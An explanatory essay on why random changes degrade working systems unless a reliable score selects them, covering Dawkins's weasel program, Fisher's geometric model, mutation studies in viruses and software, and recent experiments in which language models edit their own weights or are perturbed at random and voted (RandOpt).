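# Random Change, Feedback and Self-Training: Why Some Self-Improvement Loops Degrade and Others Succeed

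## What a self-improvement loop consists of

A self-improvement loop repeatedly changes a system, sometimes scores the result, and starts the next round from whatever it kept. Programmers have built such loops since the 1950s. Today they mostly build them around language models, the programs behind chatbots, in the hope that a model can do part of the work of improving itself. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that needs no continuous human annotation or correction and in which each round builds on the results of earlier ones. This definition allows outside help, such as a separate program that checks the answers.

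Some of these loops work, and some ruin the system they started with.

### The claim

A mutation is a change made without knowing its effect. Mutations to a system that already works well lower its expected performance, unless a reliable process selects which ones to keep.

A little arithmetic shows where the loss comes from. Suppose a mutation helps with probability p (the improvement rate) and then adds g points on average. With probability q it does harm, and then it costs h points. A loop that keeps every mutation expects to gain

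pg − qh

points per round. In a system that works well, q is usually much larger than p, because there are many more ways to break a working thing than to improve it, and the total comes out negative. Now add a score that never errs, and discard every mutation that makes things worse. The qh term disappears and pg remains, which may be tiny but is never negative. The mutations are exactly as blind as before. (Population genetics has a general formula for this balance, the Price equation.)

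A loop with a good enough score can improve through random variation alone, because pg is positive whenever p is. The formula also does not depend on whether a mutation comes from inside or outside the system, so it does not imply that no system can improve itself.

### Dawkins's weasel

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins gave the standard illustration in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). He used a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, there are 27^28 possible strings of that length, or about 1.2 × 10^40. A computer typing 10 million random strings a second would on average need about 3 × 10^15 times the present age of the universe to produce the line.

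Dawkins's program also starts from a random string, but it then goes round four steps:

1. **Propose.** Copy the string many times, with a small chance of a random error at each character.
2. **Score.** Compare each copy with the target phrase.
3. **Keep.** Retain the copy that resembles the target most and throw the others away.
4. **Repeat.** Start again from the retained copy.

His program reached the phrase in generation 43. The speed is easier to explain with a simpler version that changes one character at a time and undoes the change if the number of matches falls. With j characters wrong, a proposal repairs one of them with probability j/28 × 1/26, or j/728, so the next repair takes 728/j proposals on average. Starting with every character wrong, the whole phrase takes an average of 728 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/28) proposals, or about 2,860. Cumulative selection is fast because the total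 time is the sum of 28 waiting times, whereas the chance of guessing the whole phrase at once is the product of 28 small probabilities.

Without the scoring step, the finished phrase decays. If every character has a 5% chance in each generation of being overwritten by a random symbol, the probability that a given character is right after t generations is 1/27 + (26/27) × 0.95^t. The table shows the expected decay alongside the number of matching characters in the strings that Dawkins printed.

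| Generation | Correct characters, with scoring (Dawkins's run) | Expected correct characters, without scoring (from the finished phrase) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 11 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.7 |
| 30 | 24 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 27 | 4.5 |
| 43 | 28 | 4.0 |

The average number of correct characters levels off at 28/27, just over one, which is the average for a random string. The phrase drifts towards noise because almost all of the about 10^40 possible strings are noise, not because any force pulls it that way.

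The example also shows why the claim is limited to something that "already works well". With 27 characters right, a random change to one character has a 1 in 728 chance of completing the phrase and a 27 in 28 chance of breaking a correct character. With none right, a random change cannot hurt. The break-even point is again 28/27 correct characters, the average for a random string, so a change to any string with two or more correct characters is more likely to hurt than help.

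The weasel program makes self-improvement look much easier than it is in real loops. Its target is known in advance, so there is no need to search for it. Its score is exact, while a real test is noisy and measures only part of what matters. The score also gives partial credit. If it showed only whether the whole phrase was right, selection could not guide the search, which would again take on the order of 10^40 tries.

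### Two early programs

Early machine learning soon ran into the partial-credit problem. In 1958 R. M. Friedberg described a machine that altered its own instructions at random while a monitor checked the result. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reports that the machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first success, on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could imagine. If the machine got no credit for solving only one half, a task made of two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, because the numbers of attempts multiply as in the weasel example.

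EURISKO did better, at least in one domain. Douglas Lenat conceived the program in 1976 to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb, and one of its tasks was to design fleets for a war game called Traveller. The science writer George Johnson describes how it fought simulated battles, adjusted the fleets and fought again. The battles showed that ships could cheaply carry enough armour against energy guns, so the program lowered its rating of that weapon from 500 to 100. Lenat recalled that the mutations were random at first, but that patterns soon emerged (more ships, more armour, smaller ships) and the program turned them into rules for later designs. Random variation started the search, the battle results separated good fleets from bad, and later proposals were no longer random.

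In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reported that operators which edited program code "almost always" turned good heuristics into useless rules, often worse than useless. Those operators had worked well in an earlier program on mathematical concepts because its programming language, LISP, was so close to mathematics. To fix the problem, Lenat created a language for heuristics in which a small edit usually produced a meaningful variant. How fast a system improves therefore depends partly on how it is written. EURISKO could also modify its own control code, but this always caused bugs. EURISKO is only one program, however, and Lenat attributed the bugs to its inadequate mastery of programming.

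### Language models, and what a loop can alter

A language model is a program that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write, the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. The model calculates the probabilities using fixed numbers called weights, and even small models have hundreds of millions of them.

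Training sets the model's weights. An optimiser measures the error of the model's predictions, uses the gradient to find which direction of change in each weight would reduce that error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. The first and largest round of training, on general text, produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning does not require examples to imitate. The model samples several answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. An evolutionary algorithm, of which the weasel program is a small example, can work without gradients. It keeps a population of candidates, copies the better-scoring ones with random changes, sometimes combines two of them, and discards the rest.

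Reinforcement learning and evolution both produce variation at random and favor the variants that score higher. Self-training fine-tunes a model on outputs that it or an earlier version produced, so the direction in which the model changes depends on how those outputs are filtered before training. Without a filter, repeated self-training can end in model collapse, in which the model loses rare cases and then accuracy.

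A self-improvement loop can change the training data, the program code around the model, the prompt or the weights. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes two lines of work. One trains models on their own filtered solutions. In the other, agents (models that act through software tools) rewrite their own code, prompts or workflows and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score. *Evo²* (2026) changes both code and weights. The model rewrites the program that governs its prompts and tools, and it trains on the outcomes of those edits. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the prompt, rewarding each edit to the model's context by how much it improves performance on later questions.

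The choice of what to change matters because some changes take far more compute to score than others. Checking an answer or running a piece of code takes little, but getting even one reliable score for a new way of training a language model takes a full training run.

### The four steps on a model's own weights

Several groups have recently let models edit their weights directly, without an optimiser. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran the complete loop on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. The model reads statistics about one or two blocks of its own weights and proposes an edit, such as adding a constant to a run of weights. An edited copy then answers two batches of maths questions with known answers. If the copy solves enough more questions in total than the current model, and does no worse on either batch, it replaces the current model and proposes the next edit.

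The best of 24 runs from the original model raised accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, from 11.8% to 61.0%. Six runs that the researchers had designated in advance gained 24.7 points on average.

Scoring was unreliable. With batches of 32 questions, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on separate validation questions, so many edits had passed by luck. Larger batches reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) scored edits more carefully. In each generation, a 27-billion-weight model wrote eight candidate edits, and the loop scored each on 500 hidden problems with four answers per problem. Only the best candidate went into the weights, and only if it beat the current model. Over five generations, accuracy rose from 73.95% to 76.45% on the hidden problems and from 76.30% to 77.75% on another 500 problems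 not used for selection. The smaller gain is more trustworthy, because picking the best of eight candidates by a noisy score tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. In the fifth generation, no candidate beat the current model, so the loop left it unchanged.

A score also has no effect unless the loop acts on it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave four sizes of one model family the same tools for editing and testing themselves. The smallest, with 2 billion weights, made no edits. The 4-billion and 9-billion models added random noise to parts of their weights. Every edit the 4-billion model tested left it unable to solve any problems, and it withdrew them at the end. The 9-billion model ran 18 tests and submitted an edit anyway, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero. It had tested only on problems the unedited model already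 failed, so there were hardly any correct answers to lose.

The 27-billion-parameter model gained 6.6 points with its best edit. Comparing it with the smaller models does not isolate the effect of selection, because the largest model also proposed better edits. It compared its internal activity on answers that finished with its activity on answers that ran out of space, and edited along the difference. But in the session that Fan and colleagues chart in detail, most of its edits also made it worse, and it dropped them. The 6.6-point gain came from a stricter version of the experiment, in which the surrounding software checked each edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to keep it. The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. Each session started from the original weights, so later edits replaced earlier ones instead of building on them. Zhang and Li's loop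 does build on earlier edits, as the weasel program does.

The proposals themselves apparently contributed little in the experiment by Ling and colleagues. Of 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, and the loop kept only 12% of the valid edits. One kept edit came with the explanation "The cost of one chair is $11." The researchers then replaced the model with a random sampler and kept the same selection rules. On GSM8K, the best random result was 32.8%, compared with 31.9% for self-editing. On MATH500, a set of harder problems, however, random search with the same budget found no improvement, while self-editing raised the score from about 7% to 17.3%.

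That is good evidence that random variation can be useful, but the small model worked poorly to begin with, which made it easy to improve. It got stuck repeating itself and never finished its answer on about 90% of questions, so any edit that broke the repetition could raise its score sharply. Even so, when Ling and colleagues applied 352 random edits one at a time, with no selection, 78 lowered GSM8K accuracy by more than sampling noise and only 24 raised it.

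## How often a random change is an improvement

The improvement rate was about 7% for the random edits that Ling and colleagues made to their small model. In other systems it is close to one half, or below one in a million. The rate depends mostly on how big the change is, how many things it disturbs at once, and how good the system was to begin with. A geometric model from 1930 combines these three factors in one formula.

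### Fisher's geometric model

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait. The optimum is the point where every trait has its best value, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation usually shifts many traits together, so Fisher treated it as a step of length r in a random direction.

Suppose the organism is at distance d from the optimum. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the step and the straight line to the optimum, so that c is 1 for a step aimed directly at it and −1 for a step directly away. The new distance d′ follows from the law of cosines:

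d′² = d² − 2drc + r²

The step helps if d′ is smaller than d, which requires c > r/(2d). A step at right angles to the line (c = 0) therefore always does harm.

A direction in n dimensions has n such cosines, one for each axis, and their squares add up to 1. Each square averages 1/n, so c is typically about 1/√n in size, and it is as often negative as positive. For large n it closely follows a bell curve, and the probability that a step helps is about

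P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If each mutation is a step a tenth as long as the distance to the optimum, r/d = 0.1. With 100 traits, r√n/2d is then 0.5, and about 31% of mutations help. With 10,000 traits, r√n/2d is 5, and about 3 in 10 million help.

The rate falls sharply because of sideways movement. With 100 traits, a step of this length typically carries the organism about 0.01d towards the optimum or away from it. The rest of the step is sideways and adds about r²/2d, or 0.005d, to the distance. A moderately lucky step moves far enough towards the optimum to make up for that. With 10,000 traits, the typical movement towards or away from the optimum shrinks to 0.001d, but the sideways movement still adds 0.005d, so a step is an improvement only if its movement towards the optimum exceeds about five standard deviations.

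Fisher concluded that complex adaptations have to evolve in small steps. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) explains that, for large n, a mutation has an appreciable chance of helping only if it is shorter than roughly d/√n. Organisms with more traits also adapt more slowly, which biologists call a "cost of complexity". *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* states that the share of beneficial mutations in Fisher's model falls as the number of traits grows.

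### Step size

Shorter steps are more likely to be improvements. As r approaches zero, P approaches one half but never reaches it because, as *Monotonicity of Fitness Landscapes and Mutation Rate Control* (2012) notes, a random step from the surface of a ball around an optimum is always more likely to lead out of the ball than into it. But a tiny step gains almost nothing even when it succeeds. The table gives the figures for 100 traits, with gains and losses as percentages of the current distance d.

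| Step length (r/d) | Chance that a step helps | Average gain per step, harmful steps discarded | Average loss per step, every step kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.8% | 0.004% | 0.00005% |
| 0.01 | 48% | 0.04% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 0.20% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.09% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.01% | 12% |

A step of 0.001d succeeds more often than a step of 0.1d but yields only a fiftieth of the gain. Very long steps gain little because they nearly always fail. If a loop keeps every change, the loss grows roughly with the square of the step length, so the shortest steps do the least damage.

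The average gain peaks at a step of about 1.22d/√n, which is 0.12d for 100 traits. About 27% of steps of this size help, and each proposal shortens the distance by about 0.2d/n on average. At that rate, halving the distance takes about 3.4n proposals, or 340 for 100 traits and 34,000 for 10,000. The process therefore remains practical even with many traits, provided the steps are short enough and the selection is reliable.

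Researchers in evolutionary computation call the narrow range of useful step sizes the evolution window. A program usually can't calculate where the window lies, because d is unknown. In the early 1970s, the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg devised the one-fifth success rule to get around this problem in evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms that work on continuous numbers. The rule requires only a count of how often recent mutations succeeded. If more than a fifth did, the steps are too small and the program lengthens them. If fewer did, it shortens them.

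The fraction is a compromise between two idealised problems. The best success rate is about 27% when only the distance to the optimum matters, as in Fisher's model, and about 18% when better designs can be reached only through a narrow corridor. The rule depends on counting successes accurately. If the score is noisy, a change that does nothing looks like a success about half the time, so the program lengthens steps it should shorten.

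Small improvements are also easily lost to noise. A mutation with a tiny benefit often disappears by chance before it can spread. Hwang and colleagues recount that this led later theorists, starting with Motoo Kimura, to conclude that mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation. A loop that scores candidates on test questions has the same problem. If a model gets half of 1,000 questions right, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so an improvement of 0.1 points can't be distinguished from noise.

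Some systems cannot take arbitrarily small steps. The smallest possible change to the weasel phrase, for example, is one character. The best number of characters to change still depends on the distance from the target, as *Monotonicity of Fitness Landscapes and Mutation Rate Control* argues for sequences in general. If all 28 characters are wrong, changing one of them helps 1 time in 26, whereas changing all of them at once helps about two times in three. If only one character is wrong, changing all of them cannot help, because it replaces the 27 correct characters with wrong ones.

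Fisher's formula gives the chance that a step of a given length is an improvement. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out that it doesn't give how often steps of each length occur. *Adaptive mutation of biochemical reaction constants* (2007) uses a variant of Fisher's model in which each mutation alters a single constant. If most mutations were very small, about half would be beneficial. Beneficial mutations are rare, so the typical mutation must be too large for improvement to be possible.

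### Mutations in living things

Biologists call the range of mutations' effects, from lethal through neutral to beneficial, the distribution of fitness effects. One way to measure it is to build mutants and test them. Rafael Sanjuán, Andrés Moya and Santiago Elena did this in 2004 with vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. They changed one genetic letter in each copy of the virus and grew the copies in competition with the original. Of 48 randomly chosen changes, about 40% killed the virus, 29% weakened it, 27% made no measurable difference and 4% improved it.

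Harmful changes therefore outnumbered beneficial ones by more than sixteen to one. However, the 4% comes from only two mutants, and a sample this small is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%.

The neutral share depends partly on how small an effect selection can act on. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate that about 16% of the relevant mutations are effectively neutral in fruit flies and about 30% in hominids, the family that includes humans. The effective population is around a million for fruit flies but only around ten thousand for hominids. Chance plays a larger part in small populations, so more slightly harmful mutations escape selection. A mutation is "neutral" in this sense if its effect is too small to matter against the noise, and the same is true of an edit to a model that is tested on a batch of questions.

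According to *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, these distributions are often similar between populations of one species, and even between domesticated species and their wild relatives. This suggests that the distributions depend more on how an organism is built than on its recent history or surroundings.

### Random edits to software

Schulte and colleagues tested whether software breaks as easily as programmers tend to think by making random edits to 22 programs, from four small sorting routines to widely used tools for compression and text search. Each edit deleted a statement or instruction, copied one to another place, or swapped two. They edited only code that at least one test ran, since changes to untested code would have passed automatically. They counted an edit as neutral if the program still compiled and passed all its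 tests.

On average, 36.8% of the edits were neutral, and the share was at least 21.2% in every program. Poor tests could explain part of this. The tests for the larger real-world programs ran only about 38% of the statements on average, and 43.7% of the edits to those programs were neutral. The sorting routines had tests with complete coverage, and 26.7% of the edits to them were neutral. Better testing lowers the neutral share but does not come close to eliminating it.

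To find out why so many edits leave a program working, Schulte and colleagues examined 35 neutral variants of a sorting program by hand. All 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten altered internal values that did not affect the result later, and six did redundant work. The others included an unreachable line and a lost optimisation. Many different programs can meet the same specification. For instance, a common sorting method splits a list in two and sorts each part separately, and it can sort either part first.

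In real systems, a large part of the variation is neutral, whereas in Fisher's model almost every step changes fitness at least slightly. The only drawback of neutral edits is the time it takes to test them, and a loop can accumulate enough of them to end up far from its starting point. Schulte and colleagues started with a sorting routine of fewer than 200 instructions and accumulated 250 edits in a row, discarding every variant that failed a test. They still had working programs at the end.

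Another experiment comes closer to measuring an improvement rate. The researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and set aside a test for each bug. They then generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program without using those tests. On average, 18.8 of the 5,000 variants per program repaired a bug. Only about a third of random edits are neutral, so this is roughly one repair per 800 random edits. Two programs accounted for two thirds of all the repairs, and three programs had none. Most repairs changed code elsewhere in the program so that the fault no longer showed.

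The three sets of measurements can be put side by side:

| System | Harmful | No measurable effect | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus, 48 random mutations | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| Software, random edits | 63% | 37% | about 0.1% (repairs of planted bugs) |
| Small language model, 352 random weight edits | 22% | 71% | 7% |

The figures support only a rough comparison. The software repairs are part of the 37%, because the ordinary tests did not detect them. The language model's score was noisy, so many of its "ineffective" edits may have done some good or harm. The model was also performing badly before anyone edited it. Even so, harmful changes outnumber beneficial ones in all three systems.

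### Random learning algorithms

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured how rare good solutions are among completely random candidates. The experiment searched for whole machine-learning algorithms built from basic mathematics. Each candidate was a small program with three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from errors. The programs could use 65 operations, all at about high-school level and none specific to neural networks or gradients.

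The first task was to fit a linear relationship between eight inputs and one output. To make random search more likely to succeed, the researchers allowed only the operations that a solution needs and made each part of the program the same length as in a known solution. Even then, only about 1 random program in 10 million did better than a hand-written method.

Real and colleagues compared this with evolution. Each cycle took a random handful of programs from a population, copied the best one, changed the copy at random and removed the oldest program from the population. A change could replace one argument of an instruction or rewrite an entire part. For the same number of programs tested, evolution found acceptable solutions five times as often. That figure understates evolution's advantage, because they counted at most one success per run.

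The gap between evolution and random search widened on harder tasks. When the data came from a small neural network, random search found nothing, while evolution reconstructed the network. When one program had to handle many different tasks, evolution also produced the standard procedure for training such a network. In a larger experiment that began with empty programs, 13 of 20 runs beat a hand-designed two-layer network on tasks held back from the search. The best algorithm then scored 84.1% at telling apart pairs of image classes, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network.

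The figure of 1 in 10 million corresponds to typing the whole weasel phrase in one attempt, so it doesn't measure how often a random change is an improvement. Evolution did well because it could build on partly working programs, and improvements to those were far more common than finished solutions.

### Why the rate depends on the representation

Random search had looked much better in earlier work on automated machine learning, where Real and colleagues note that advanced methods were often only marginally superior to it. Those searches assembled networks from layers that experts had designed, so good solutions were common. Whether random search succeeds therefore depends on the parts it combines.

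Lenat had come to a similar view decades earlier. His 1976 program AM started from 115 simple mathematical concepts, such as set equality. It stored their definitions as short pieces of Lisp code and made new concepts by editing the code, for example by feeding the result of one function into another, dropping an argument or removing a recursion.

A definition of equality for lists shows why this worked. Two lists are equal if their first elements are equal and the rest of each list is equal, and an empty list is equal only to another empty list. This definition takes only a few lines of Lisp. Deleting the comparison of first elements leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length. This single blind deletion turns equality into the idea behind counting, and it is how AM reached numbers. AM's edits also produced plenty of junk, such as a concept that checked whether two things were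 equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a set.

At first Lenat credited AM's success to its 250 heuristics, which picked promising topics and judged the results. He thought AM eventually stopped making discoveries because it could not invent new heuristics, which EURISKO was meant to do. When the same kinds of edit turned good heuristics into bad ones, he revised his explanation. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown gave the "crucial and unique role" to representation, arguing that Lisp suited mathematics but not heuristics.

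For example, one of EURISKO's rules tries to split a list of tasks into about three smaller lists if it is more than four times as long as the average list. If this rule were one block of code and a random edit deleted the comparison with the average, the program would split every list it had, which is worse than having no rule.

Lenat explains that EURISKO's new language broke each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. The program also kept a description of each type of slot, including what kind of entry belonged there. An edit could change one property and leave the others intact. In Fisher's terms, the new language reduced the number of traits that a single mutation disturbs. Schulte and colleagues got a similar benefit by moving whole statements, since random changes to single characters would mostly produce programs that do not compile.

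The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It was proposed after the results were known, and it rests on a comparison between mathematics and heuristics, which differ in more than their fit with Lisp. A good starting language is also not enough, because new concepts build on earlier ones and their definitions have to stay just as compact. AM did not keep up its run of discoveries, and Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

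Representation also matters for neural networks, where an edit can change any of billions of weights, and for loops in which a language model writes the edits and rarely proposes nonsensical code.

### Why the rate falls as a system improves

Fisher's formula also shows what happens to one system over time. Keep the number of traits at 100 and the step length at a tenth of the original distance, and let the system approach the optimum:

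| Remaining distance (share of the original) | Chance that a step helps |
|---|---|
| 100% | 31% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 25% | 2.3% |
| Less than 5% | 0 |

The last row is exact because a step more than twice as long as the remaining distance ends farther from the optimum than it started, even when it points straight at the optimum. The weasel program slows down simply because it has fewer errors left to repair.

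A system can also get stuck well short of the optimum. For example, two mutations may each bring an organism closer but overshoot when combined, so once it has one, the other becomes harmful. Hwang and colleagues analysed Fisher's model with a fixed list of possible mutations. They found that the average number of dead ends, combinations that no single change can improve, grows exponentially with the length of the list, even though the underlying space has only one peak. They also caution that a comparison across several biological datasets cast doubt on how widely models of this type apply.

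The weight-editing loops fit the pattern loosely. Ling and colleagues found many useful edits in a model that rarely finished its answers, while in one generation of Zhang and Li's loop, none of eight candidates improved on their much stronger model. But the two loops differed in many other ways, and eight is a very small sample.

Shorter steps raise the success rate again, and Rechenberg's rule adjusts the step length automatically. But the gains shrink in proportion to the distance from the optimum, so at a tenth of the original distance, the best step gains a tenth as much. If the score changes in proportion to distance, a test needs about 100 times as many questions to detect that smaller gain as reliably.

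## Random changes to large pretrained networks

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that a random change to all the weights of a large language model often helps. They added a small random number to every weight and tested the altered copies. With the largest model, more than half of the copies did at least as well on a given test as the original. By Fisher's formula, such a change should almost never help, because the model already works well and has billions of weights.

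### Solution density

Gan and Isola call the success rate of such changes the solution density. For a model with weights θ and a test score s, the density at margin m is

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here ε is the noise, which consists of one random number per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For example, the density at a margin of five points is the chance that the noise raises the score by at least five points. At a margin of zero, the density is the improvement rate plus the share of changes that leave the score the same.

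They measured the density with σ = 0.005 on Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Out of 500 random changes to the smallest model, practically none matched or beat the original on GSM8K, compared with 64% for the largest model. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest. The density of changes that beat the original by larger margins also grew with model size.

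The percentages include ties, so they overstate the improvement rate. They also come from a single noise size. The same noise may disturb a small model more than a large one, so part of the growth could be due to step size.

Most of the helpful changes improve performance on some tasks but not others. Gan and Isola ranked 500 altered copies on seven tasks, including maths, programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. Their measure of specialisation, spectral discordance, is one minus the average correlation between the rankings. It is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task, and 1 if their ranks on different tasks are unrelated. Spectral discordance rose with model size, and the copies that gained most on one task tended to get worse at others. Random errors in the scores also lower the correlations, so the measure probably exaggerates how specialised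 the copies are.

The effect depends on pretraining. Gan and Isola's method left untrained networks of every size with near-zero accuracy on Countdown. It also failed on GPT-2, an early model with about 0.1 billion weights. They reproduced the pattern in a toy network that predicts the next value of a curve. Noise did not help an untrained network, or one trained only on straight lines, which already predicted straight lines almost perfectly. When the network had been trained on a mixture of lines and waves, however, noise produced many different continuations, and some fitted the test line much better than the original prediction.

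### RandOpt

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method, RandOpt, which has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the model, typically 5,000, and add different noise to each, with σ set to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every copy on 200 questions with known answers.
3. Keep the best K copies, typically 50.
4. To answer a new question, run all K copies and return the most common answer.

On the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, RandOpt raised accuracy on Countdown from 10.0% to 58.4% and on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1%. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, reached about 83% on GSM8K with the same training compute. But RandOpt took a vote of 50 copies, while PPO and GRPO each gave a single answer. Evolution strategies, another method based on random changes, reached 87.9% on GSM8K when it also used 50 votes.

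Some of the gain comes from formatting. Gan and Isola rescored the 3-billion-weight model on GSM8K with a strict checker that rejected correct numbers in the wrong place. Under this checker, fixing the format of answers that were already right added 19.0 points, about three fifths of the improvement. Solving problems that the original model had got wrong added 12.3 points, which is still a large gain. Only 0.7% of the questions went from right to wrong.

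### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then looked for a smaller change with the same effect. On Countdown, adding noise to all the weights of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, raised accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to a single component of the network's first block recovered at least 85% of that gain, whichever component they chose.

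They then left the weights unchanged. Each "copy" is the original model plus its own fixed list of random numbers, which raise or lower its score for each possible token. One copy might lean slightly towards "so" over "therefore" in everything it writes. The other steps are the same as in RandOpt. With 5,000 candidates for each method, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of weight noise in 22 of 28 model-task combinations, better in three and worse in three.

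Such crude changes can help because a vote among the copies can be far more accurate than the individual copies, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose each of 50 copies has a 40% chance of getting a question right, and no single wrong answer has more than a 10% chance. The right answer then wins the vote more than 99% of the time, even though most of the copies are usually wrong.

If variety and voting are enough, the original model should do about as well by answering each question 50 times, since random sampling already varies its answers. Dufour and colleagues compared all three methods (the number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights):

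| Model and task | Original, one answer | RandOpt | Random output biases | Plain majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 13.7% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
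| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.3% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 7.2% |

For the two larger models, plain voting accounts for most or all of the gain. This conflicts with Gan and Isola's original results, where plain voting on Countdown reached only 66.8% with OLMo-3-7B and 12.8% with Qwen2.5-3B. Dufour and colleagues used the original study's released prompts and scoring, so the difference probably comes from how each team sampled answers. If the higher figures are right, RandOpt has no clear advantage over plain voting on Countdown for these models.

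Selection matters more when the model is weak. Qwen2.5-1.5B gives so many wrong answers on Countdown that a plain vote often fails, and removing the worst copies first makes the vote more reliable. Part of the gap between plain voting and weight noise comes from the sampling settings. In another version of the comparison, plain voting with the best amount of randomness reached 34.3%, against 37.4% for weight noise.

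Selection works here because each copy keeps the same random change for every question. Ordinary sampling draws new randomness for every answer, so a lucky score on the 200 selection questions would not carry over to later ones.

A copy can also score higher without having learned anything about the task. One of the seven tasks is to sort chemical reactions into ten classes, and 31.9% of the test reactions belong to the most common class. RandOpt raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 6.3% to exactly 31.9%, the score a program would get by always naming that class.

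Another experiment points to voting. In *Modular Norm RandOpt*, Yoshihara and Hamade (2026) scaled the noise separately for each part of the network, using settings tuned on Countdown. On GSM8K, 25 candidates with this noise did better than the best 25 of 300 candidates with ordinary noise. All 25 candidates with the scaled noise voted, so their result did not depend on selection on GSM8K. Yoshihara and Hamade estimate that a higher share of good candidates would have reduced the number needed by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.8, not 12. Most of the improvement came from a better spread of correct votes across the questions.

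Dufour and colleagues tested no language model above 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola measured solution density in models with up to 32 billion. Dufour and colleagues therefore do not rule out the possibility that larger models have useful variants near their weights that changes to output biases cannot reproduce.

### The best copies on new questions

A vote can succeed even if no single copy is much better than the original. To find out how good the best copy is, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, reran RandOpt with 1,000 candidates. The table gives the average change from the original model, in percentage points, over five runs:

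| Model and task | Best copy, selection questions | Best copy, new questions | Vote of the best 20, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | +13.7 | +3.4 | +34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | +7.3 | +4.6 | +10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | +4.3 | +0.2 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | +5.3 | −1.2 | +12.6 |

When many copies are tested, much of the top score is luck. If 1,000 equally good copies had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would on average be almost 10 points too high. Dufour and colleagues found a gap of about that size on Countdown, where the best copy of OLMo-3-7B gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. In a check on 200 new questions, high-scoring copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%. The noise seems to have helped a little, and choosing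 individual copies by score added almost nothing.

A larger selection set reduces the problem. Cendra and colleagues also tried a search that used earlier scores to choose the next candidate. In that search, increasing the number of selection questions from 200 to 1,000 raised the worst of nine GSM8K runs from about 68.2% to 70.6%, and the best from 71.0% to 73.5%.

The broadest test on new questions covers 18 models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026, *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*) scored 300 altered copies of each model on 32 questions at several noise sizes. They retested the best 20 at each size on 64 new questions, and counted a copy as an expert if it gained at least 10 points and still wrote fluently. On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the retested copies were experts. The share was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, 12% for the larger Qwen3.6-27B, and at most 3% for ten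 of the models. On nine other behaviours, such as answering in French or repeating the input, the average was 1.3%.

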